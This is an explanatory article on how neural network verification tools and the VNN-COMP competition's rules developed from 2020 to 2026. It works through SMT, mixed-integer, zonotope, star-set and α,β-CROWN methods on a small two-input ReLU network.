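# How neural network verification methods changed across VNN-COMP, 2020 to 2026

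## What does a VNN-COMP entrant have to prove, and how is it scored?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between software tools that try to prove statements about trained neural networks. It began in 2020, when research groups were publishing so many of these tools that practitioners had trouble choosing between them, and reached its seventh edition in 2026. A typical statement is that an image classifier keeps the same label as long as each pixel changes only within a small limit. Testing cannot establish this, because the altered images form a continuum and any number of trials leaves almost all of them untried. A verifier has to either prove the statement for the whole continuum or produce one input on which it fails.

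### The property and its negation

Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the formal definition. A network N turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers N(x). A precondition φ picks out the inputs that count, and a postcondition ψ picks out the acceptable outputs. The property holds if:

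for every x, if x satisfies φ, then N(x) satisfies ψ.

Nobody can work through "every x" one at a time, so verifiers look for an exception instead:

there is an x that satisfies φ and for which N(x) violates ψ.

Exactly one of these two statements is true, so settling either settles both. The second is more practical to work with because checking it means finding out whether anything meets a set of constraints, a form of problem that logic solvers and optimisation software already accept. The labels also come from these tools, and they can look backwards at first because SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the property is false. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds.

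Image robustness is the most popular kind of property. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. For an image that the network correctly labels as class t and a small number ε, the precondition admits every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, and the postcondition requires class t to keep the highest score. The negation of the postcondition is a list of alternatives (class 1 scores at least as high as t, or class 2 does, and so on), and the verifier must rule out all of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark that uses images of 3,072 numbers and an ε of 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

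The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved, for instance, that the 42 networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within a precisely defined region. For another property, their tool found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output did not match the lookup table.

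These networks have been in the competition since 2020. An instance is one verification task, consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances. In 2026 the time limit for each was 116 seconds. Katz and colleagues had needed about 110 hours in total to check the first property alone on 41 networks, and their tool timed out on the other four.

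### A network with two inputs

The source of the difficulty already shows in a network that anyone can check by hand. Let x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and let

z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5.

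The method that takes the least computation is to carry a lower and an upper limit through each step. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These limits neither prove nor disprove the property, because 4 is more than 2.5 but perhaps no input reaches it.

In fact none comes close. For z1 to be 2, both inputs must be 1, and then z2 is 0. The intervals keep the range of each quantity and lose the fact that z1 and z2 depend on the same two inputs, so they leave room for z1 = z2 = 2, a combination that never occurs. To get the exact answer, one can go through the signs of z1 and z2:

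| z1 | z2 | y simplifies to | Largest y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 2, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2. The property holds, and the correct verdict is UNSAT.

Within each row the network is linear, so the problem is easy to solve. The difficulty comes from the number of rows. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive over the allowed inputs, and both neurons here are unstable. If the precondition were tighter, with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, neither z1 nor z2 could go below zero, so both neurons would be stable and only the first row would remain. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2^n rows, though there may be fewer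 because some combinations of signs can contradict each other. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90.

No tool goes through a list like that. Katz and colleagues often saw that once their tool had fixed the signs of about a tenth of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds determined the signs of all the others.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite answer. The interval method is sound, since y really never exceeds 4, but it is incomplete because it can only return "unknown" on the two-input network, however long it runs. The table of cases is both sound and complete, but the work it requires can double with every unstable neuron. An adversarial attack, which searches for a bad input by following the network's gradients, can establish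 SAT, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove UNSAT.

Entrants differ in both respects. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound in general and complete for ReLU networks, though rounding error can still make a theoretically sound method unsound in practice. SobolBox instead samples inputs, adjusts the most promising ones to produce more extreme outputs, and may answer UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. On the two-input network, it would find values of y up to about 2 and could correctly answer UNSAT without having proved anything. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". In the main part of the 2026 competition, SobolBox got credit for 204 UNSAT answers and had two results marked incorrect, so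 an unsound tool can be right most of the time.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for any NP-complete problem.

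The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT there are true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment makes at least one item true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause with items q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

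which is 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. That takes one ReLU per clause. Add up the clause values and ask whether the sum can equal the number of clauses: a verifier that answers this has solved the puzzle.

One gap remains, because a network's inputs can be fractions. Katz and colleagues added a small component meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this component lets through every value between 0 and 1, and replaced it with

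max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They found a second flaw in the argument that the problem is in NP at all. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that its numbers can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs instead, in effect naming the right row of the table and leaving the rest to linear programming. The claim survived; the original proof did not.

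Their repair also shows that the difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, even if the rest of the network is large. Without the limit, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that the problem remains NP-hard when every activation is a ReLU. These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. The competition also has a benchmark of the harder kind, SAT ReLU, which consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems encoded as one-layer networks. Half of the problems are solvable, and the correct verdict for each is known beforehand.

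### The competition's rules

Entrants receive each network as a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and each property in VNN-LIB, a language for stating the constraints a counterexample must meet. Related instances form a benchmark, and the rules cap their combined time limits at six hours. Teams may tune their tools to each benchmark but must fix their settings before the organisers release the final test instances.

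The organisers run everything on rented Amazon machines, and each team picks the type that suits its method. The 2026 choices were 64 virtual processor cores with no graphics processor (GPU), 32 cores with a newer GPU, or 8 cores with an older one. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of these machines at around three dollars an hour, so a team that wants a GPU gets fewer processor cores.

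A correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points on it and multiply by 100, so that all benchmarks have equal weight. As a result, an instance counts for more in a small benchmark than in a large one. If the best tool solves every instance, each of the 12 in the control benchmark cersyve is worth 8.3 points of the final score, while each of the 1,080 in the language benchmark safeNLP is worth less than a tenth of a point.

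For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network to check that it violates the property. An UNSAT answer comes with nothing comparable to check, so if a tool wrongly answers UNSAT and no other tool finds a counterexample, the error goes unnoticed and the tool earns 10 points. The SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench benchmarks were created partly for this reason. SoundnessBench contains deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. As of 2026, the organisers were still only planning to explore using the known answers from benchmarks like these as the ground truth.

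### What changed between editions

The scoring rules have moved several times, mostly in the first four years.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the tools | the teams | organisers | organisers | organisers |
| Correct answer | no scoring | 10, or 1 for an easy counterexample | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | no scoring | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Bonus for the two fastest tools | none | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | none |
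| Disagreements | no ruling | majority vote | valid counterexample | valid counterexample |

The 2020 call for participation in VNN-COMP described a friendly competition without rankings. Teams tested their own tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so their times were not comparable. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report that the competition moved to common file formats and to cloud machines that the organisers controlled.

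Under the majority vote of 2021, a tool that alone found a real counterexample could be outvoted by several that had missed it. Müller and colleagues date the present rule and a standard file format for counterexamples to 2022. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the edition that introduced the larger penalty and ended the speed bonus. Since then, how quickly a tool answers within the time limit has not affected its score. The next two reports repeat the sentence about dropping the bonus "as opposed to previous years", so the change is easy to misdate.

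VNN-COMP introduced two tracks in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one team but fewer than half vote for it. Both tracks are scored, each with its own ranking. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks and 245 instances.

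The 2026 edition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express properties that relate several networks, and tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin, to allow for rounding, but a margin on the inputs lets in points outside the permitted range. Suppose a tool must check that y is at most 2 for the two-input network, which is true. The point x1 = 1.00005, x2 = 0 gives y = 2.0001, but x1 is just out of range. With a margin on the inputs, one tool could prove the property, another could "refute" it with this point, and both could in principle count as correct. The input must now satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output violates the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but its counterexample no longer counts against a rival that answered UNSAT.

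## How do SMT, mixed-integer, abstract-interpretation and star-set verifiers work?

The two-input network's output y has a true maximum of 2, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. Intervals gave an upper bound of 4, which is too loose to prove this. All four families of verifier do better, and the network is small enough to work through each by hand. Below, r1 and r2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs, so y = r1 + r2.

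### SMT solving

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. A ReLU network can be encoded directly by writing each neuron as an either-or statement: either z1 ≤ 0 and r1 = 0, or z1 ≥ 0 and r1 = z1. A general-purpose solver then tends to try the combinations one after another, which is slow. Katz and colleagues gave four such solvers eight simple ACAS Xu queries, all of which had a solution, and allowed four hours for each. Two of the solvers solved none of the queries and the other two solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Katz and colleagues' own tool, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

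Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value falls outside its bounds, simplex changes it and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. Once all variables are within their bounds, it picks a ReLU whose values don't satisfy the function and corrects one of them. This may push another variable out of bounds, which Reluplex must then repair.

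On the small network, the question is whether y can reach 2.5. Suppose the tool tries r1 = 2 and r2 = 0.5. To match r1, z1 has to be 2, which forces x1 = x2 = 1, but then z2 is 0 and disagrees with r2. Raising z2 to 0.5 means lowering x2 to 0.5, so z1 drops to 1.5 and disagrees with r1 again. The repairs could go on like this forever, because there is no solution to find. After five repairs to the same ReLU (a number that Katz and colleagues settled on by experiment), Reluplex splits on it:

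- If z1 ≤ 0, then r1 = 0. Since r2 is at most 2, y cannot reach 2.5, whatever the sign of z2.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then y = x1 + x2 + r2, which might still reach 2.5, so the tool splits on z2 as well. If z2 ≤ 0, y is x1 + x2, and if z2 ≥ 0, y is 2·x1. Neither can exceed 2.

The answer is UNSAT after three cases, one fewer than the four rows in the table of signs. When a solution exists, Reluplex may not need to split at all. In Katz and colleagues' worked example, which also has two ReLUs, the repairs alone lead to a solution.

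Two other techniques reduce the number of cases. Reluplex tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs, which often fixes the sign of a ReLU's input without a split. It also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex abandons the sixth, seventh and eighth together. Even so, proving the first ACAS Xu property on 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits, and each split can require many simplex steps. Exact fractions would make every step at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses floating-point numbers and checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness.

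Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, but by the time it first entered VNN-COMP in 2021, it already combined several methods. According to the team's description in the report by Bak and colleagues, Marabou first tightened the limits on every neuron with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method. Some processor cores then solved a mixed-integer version of the problem with Gurobi, while the rest ran a new search procedure that the team had developed.

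*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a procedure called DeepSoI has since replaced Reluplex as the default. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU is from agreement and tries to reduce the total to zero, whereas Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time. If DeepSoI fails, Marabou splits on the ReLU that affects the total most.

Marabou can also provide a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which VNN-COMP does not require. The certificate lists the cases the search covered and gives, for each one, a linear equation that cannot hold within the variables' bounds. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu instances. As of 2024, it could not produce them while solving in parallel, so a team that wanted certificates had to give up the speed of parallel solving.

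### Mixed-integer programming

A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. A mixed-integer program is the same thing with some variables restricted to whole numbers. One such variable for each unstable neuron is enough to describe a ReLU network exactly. In the version used by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a ReLU with output r, whose input z lies between l and u, becomes

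r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u·a

r ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1

The value of a selects one of the two sides of the ReLU. If a is 0, the third line forces r to be 0, and the second then allows only z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the fourth line forces r to equal z, and the first then allows only z ≥ 0.

Solvers start by relaxing the problem. They let a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the whole thing into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the third and fourth lines leaves a single upper limit:

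r ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

In the small network, l is −2 and u is 2 for both neurons, so r1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and r2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The relaxation reaches 3, for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it sets a to 0.75 for both neurons and both r1 and r2 to 1.5. The network's real output there is 2. Since 3 is more than 2.5, the solver has to start fixing the values of a to 0 or 1. Setting a to 0 for the first neuron lowers the limit to 2. Setting it to 1 leaves the limit at 3, so the solver also fixes a for the second neuron and gets a limit of 2 for either value. The exact maximum is therefore 2, and the solver has gone through the same three cases as Reluplex.

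The values of l and u matter because they appear in the constraints. If the limits for the small network are set to −10 and 10, which is correct but loose, the whole-number version still gives 2, but the relaxation gives 11 instead of 3, so the solver can rule out far fewer cases early. Tighter limits can also show that a neuron is stable, in which case it needs no whole-number variable. The 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* notes that the older NSVerify needed a preset constant m for its encoding, whereas MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, computes limits for the neurons beforehand.

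To save time, MIPVerify computes intervals first and solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign the intervals don't determine. On one classifier of handwritten digits, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate l and u with a symmetric pair, −M and M, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the limits for later layers.

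Their results also show that a network's size is a poor guide to how long it takes to verify. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable neurons on an average image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The largest network they verified had 107,496 ReLUs, compared with 300 in ACAS Xu, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The difference in size overstates the advance, because the larger network had been trained to be provably robust and misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images. Tjeng and colleagues also found MIPVerify 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a digit's label, though they took the Reluplex times from another paper.

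MIPVerify entered VNN-COMP only in 2020, according to the participant list in Brix and colleagues. Venus, which entered in 2020 and 2021, used the same kind of encoding but also looked for dependencies between neurons. If one ReLU can be active only when another is inactive, the solver can skip every case in which both are active. Venus added constraints expressing these dependencies during the search, and chose its splits to reduce the number of integer variables in the remaining problems.

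ERAN's 2021 entry used a partial encoding, which keeps integer variables for some neurons and relaxes the others. This saves time but does not always tighten the limit. On the small network, the limit stays at 3 with one integer variable. ERAN also used relaxations that cover several neurons together. One such constraint for the small network is r1 + r2 ≤ 2, which proves the property without splitting and does not follow from separate triangle relaxations of the two neurons. Such constraints are hard to find in a network with thousands of neurons.

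### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation represents a whole set of inputs as a simple shape and pushes that shape through the network. After each layer, the shape must contain every value the network could produce, but it may contain others too. If every value in the final shape satisfies the property, so does the network. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), Gehr and colleagues introduced AI2, an analyser of this kind for convolutional networks, in 2018. It used zonotopes, shapes defined by a centre plus weighted vectors, with each weight ranging independently from −1 to 1.

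For the small network, write x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are the weights. The first layer gives

z1 = e1 + e2

z2 = e1 − e2

and this is exact, because a zonotope passes through any linear layer without error. It also keeps the link between z1 and z2 that the intervals lost.

An unstable ReLU bends the shape, and a zonotope cannot bend, so the tool has to enclose the result in a slightly larger zonotope. Take a straight line through the origin with slope λ = u/(u − l). At z = 0 the ReLU touches this line. At z = l and at z = u it lies above the line by the same amount, −u·l/(u − l), and everywhere else the gap is smaller. Raise the line by half that amount, μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)), and the ReLU never strays from it by more than μ in either direction. A new weight, e_new, covers the difference:

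r = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the same step geometrically, as a parallelogram drawn around the graph of the ReLU. With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 1/2. Each neuron gets a new weight of its own, e3 or e4:

r1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

r2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2

The upper bound is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3, the same as with the triangle, because the parallelogram and the triangle share their upper edge. The lower bound is −1, which is looser than the 0 from plain intervals, because the parallelogram extends below zero. Calculating these bounds takes only multiplication and addition, so no solver is needed.

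Each unstable neuron adds error, which carries into the next layer. Wider limits on z make the next parallelogram larger, so the error can grow quickly with depth. Narrower input ranges reduce it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) includes an example network with the same weights, but with inputs between 0 and 1. The first neuron is then stable and needs no new weight. The paper gives a maximum of 3, but it allows twice as much error at the second neuron as the formula above requires. With the formula, the maximum is 2.5.

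Splitting the input range can therefore finish the proof on the original inputs. For x1 between −1 and 0, the zonotope gives y ≤ 4/3. For x1 between 0 and 1, it gives y ≤ 8/3, which is slightly too high, so we split that half again at x2 = 0. Each of the two pieces then gives a bound of exactly 2.5, and the property holds. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, as in ACAS Xu. An image has thousands, so halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bound.

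ERAN's developers described it as using abstract interpretation to set up a linear or mixed-integer program. RefineZono, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also combines these techniques. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains that RefineZono runs a zonotope analysis first and, if the result is inconclusive, passes the bounds it has found to a mixed-integer solver. On a network with 150 neurons, this was faster than MIPVerify. For one hard ACAS Xu problem, RefineZono first split the input range into 6,300 regions.

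Two later entrants, PyRAT and CORA, also rely on zonotopes and split the problem when the first attempt fails. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for 2026, PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once and repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could still violate the property. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) credits PyRAT's developers with a version that allows linear inequalities between the zonotope's weights. A zonotope with such inequalities is, in effect, a star set.

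### Star sets

A star set is also a centre plus weighted vectors, but its weights must jointly satisfy linear constraints. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) describes the two standard ways of passing a star set through a ReLU layer.

The exact method splits the star at every unstable neuron. In the small network, the star's weights α1 and α2 each lie between −1 and 1, with z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 − α2. The first ReLU splits the star into a piece with α1 + α2 < 0, where the tool sets the first coordinate to 0, and a piece with α1 + α2 ≥ 0, which stays as it is. The second ReLU splits both pieces, giving four stars, one for each row of the table of signs. A linear program finds the largest y in each star. These maxima are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the property holds.

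Reluplex and the mixed-integer solver needed only three cases because they stopped exploring a case as soon as a limit ruled it out. Exact star-set analysis computes every piece of the output, including pieces irrelevant to the property, so it can describe all the counterexamples when a property fails. If the small network had to keep y at or below 1.5, the star for two positive signs would show that every input with x1 above 0.75 and x2 between −x1 and x1 violates the property. A whole region of counterexamples is more useful for repairing a network than a single bad input. However, the number of stars can double with every unstable neuron, so exact analysis soon becomes too slow.

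The approximate method keeps a single star. For each unstable neuron, it adds a new weight for the neuron's output and relates it to the input using the three sides of the triangle from the mixed-integer relaxation. It therefore gives 3 again on the small network. Antal and colleagues call this the least conservative result possible with convex linear constraints. That is true for one neuron at a time, but relaxing two neurons together can give a tighter result, as the joint constraint r1 + r2 ≤ 2 shows.

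Since the triangle lies inside the zonotope's parallelogram, an approximate star is at least as precise as a zonotope with the same l and u. It can take longer to compute, because finding the exact range of a neuron means solving linear programs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) calculates that for a set of images of 224 by 224 pixels with 32 channels, finding the ranges alone would take about 10 hours if each program took a hundredth of a second. Its method therefore estimates the ranges from the limits on the weights first, and solves linear programs only where the estimate is inconclusive.

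Their ImageStar stores the centre and the vectors as images, so a convolutional layer can act on them directly. It let them verify properties of VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. The input sets were small, though, and came from particular adversarial attacks, so they were much easier to verify than sets in which every pixel can vary.

Tran and colleagues built ImageStars into NNV, a MATLAB tool that competed in 2020, 2021 and 2026. The 2026 version first searches for counterexamples, then tries increasingly precise analyses, ending with the exact one. Stanley Bak's nnenum had combined methods in a similar way by 2021. It used three types of zonotope and the approximate star set, and split on ReLUs in parallel when these were not precise enough.

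### Splitting cases and tightening bounds

Every complete method here relies on splitting, either on the sign of a neuron or on the range of an input, and how often it splits depends on how tight its bounds are. For example, the triangle and the zonotope both prove a weaker property of the small network, that y is at most 3, without splitting. Intervals fail to prove it even after splitting on both neurons, because they still allow r1 = r2 = 2 when z1 and z2 are both positive. Splitting on neurons makes a verifier complete only if its bounds track how the neurons depend on the inputs.

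Tighter bounds in one layer also tighten the bounds in the next, so they help every method. This is why the 2021 entrants are hard to sort into families. Marabou came from SMT solving but ran a mixed-integer solver, Venus used a form of bound propagation, and nnenum used zonotopes alongside stars. The methods still differed in how much computation a bound took. Linear programs give tight bounds, but the simplex method has to run its steps in sequence because each depends on the last. Zonotopes give looser bounds through matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can run for many cases at once.

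## How does GPU bound propagation with branch-and-bound work?

α,β-CROWN, the tool that took first place in 2026, gets bounds close to those of a linear program, mostly from matrix multiplications. It works backwards from the network's output to its inputs. If the resulting limit is too loose, it splits the problem and repeats the calculation for many pieces at once.

### Working backwards from the output

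The best-known methods of this kind are CROWN, from 2018, and DeepPoly, from 2019. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, place both in one family. Each encloses an unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u, between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ r ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle from the mixed-integer relaxation. The bottom of the triangle bends at zero, and here a single line through the origin has to replace it. Any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid because the line never rises above the ReLU.

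To find an upper limit on y, the method writes y in terms of the last layer's ReLU outputs and replaces each one with a line. It uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Then it writes each neuron's input in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. On the small network this gives

y = r1 + r2

≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1)

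= (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2

= x1 + 2

Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3, compared with the bound of 4 from intervals. The last step needs no solver, even with thousands of inputs, because a linear expression is largest when every input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit.

The method needs l and u for each unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. In a deeper network, it finds these bounds by treating each neuron as the output and working backwards from there.

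### Tuning the slopes: α-CROWN

The slope α played no part in that calculation, because both coefficients were positive. It would matter if the property were that y is never less than x1, which is also true. With the same α for both neurons, the lower lines give

y − x1 ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 − x1 = (2α − 1)·x1

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −1 if α is 0 or 1. If α is ½, the smallest value is 0, which proves the property.

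α-CROWN, the method of Xu and colleagues, searches for good slopes by gradient descent, using the same software that trains neural networks. It can stop at any time, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can even do better, because changing the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u in later ones. A linear program has to take l and u as given, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. Xu and colleagues put the speed advantage over linear programming at one or two orders of magnitude.

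### The branch-and-bound loop

Better slopes cannot prove that y is at most 2.5, because the bound of 3 doesn't depend on them. The tool has to split. It keeps a pool of unproved subproblems, takes some out, splits each on an unstable neuron and bounds the two halves. It discards the halves it can prove and returns the rest to the pool. If the pool is empty, the answer is UNSAT. On the small network the search goes like this:

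| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no split | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |

The three proved subproblems cover every input, so the property holds. Reluplex and the mixed-integer solver went through the same three cases.

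The search can also end with a counterexample. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) looks for one by running the input at which the bound is worst through the real network. For the unsplit problem, one such input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0. The network outputs 2 there, which does not violate the property.

### Bringing the split into the bound: β-CROWN

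The bound for z1 ≤ 0 in the table is the largest value over the whole square of inputs, including points where z1 is positive. That did no harm here, but it often does. Suppose the network had a third neuron with input z3 = x1 + 0.5·x2, which lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Its upper line is

r3 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.75

and the largest value over the square is 1.5, at x1 = x2 = 1. In the subproblem with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, that point isn't allowed.

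Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the constraint back with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Because x1 + x2 is at most 0, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) can only raise the right-hand side or leave it unchanged, so the result is still an upper bound:

r3 ≤ (0.5 − β)·x1 + (0.25 − β)·x2 + 0.75

With β = 0.25 the x2 term disappears, and the largest value over the square falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the lowest that any β gives. The tool tunes β and the slopes together, using gradients. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed l and u, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints.

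The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory splits. Suppose one split requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and another, on a different neuron, requires x1 + x2 − 0.5 ≥ 0. No input satisfies both, but plain CROWN ignores these constraints and may still have a loose bound when there are no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues show that this makes the search incomplete, and they fall back on linear programming when the search gets stuck. In β-CROWN, giving both constraints the same multiplier β cancels x1 and x2 and lowers the upper bound by 0.5·β. Raising β can therefore lower the bound without limit, which shows that the subproblem is empty.

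### Why the method suits GPUs

Each step backwards through a layer multiplies the coefficients by that layer's weights. All subproblems of an instance share the same weights, so a GPU can stack their coefficients and process hundreds or thousands of subproblems together. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400 on image classifiers. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the batch size to fill the GPU's memory. A linear-programming solver normally runs on a CPU and solves subproblems one at a time, or a few at a time on several cores.

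Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 properties of an image classifier, with an hour for each property. An older verifier based on linear programming bounded an average of 1,021 subproblems in 2,368 seconds, or about one every two seconds. β-CROWN, using the same rule to choose its splits, bounded an average of 509,609 in 226 seconds, or about 2,250 per second. The older verifier's figures came from its own developers and may reflect different hardware.

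### Choosing what to split

Splitting input ranges suits only networks with few inputs, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs, according to earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues. Neuron splitting can go no further once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign. At that point, the network is linear and β-CROWN's bound can be exact.

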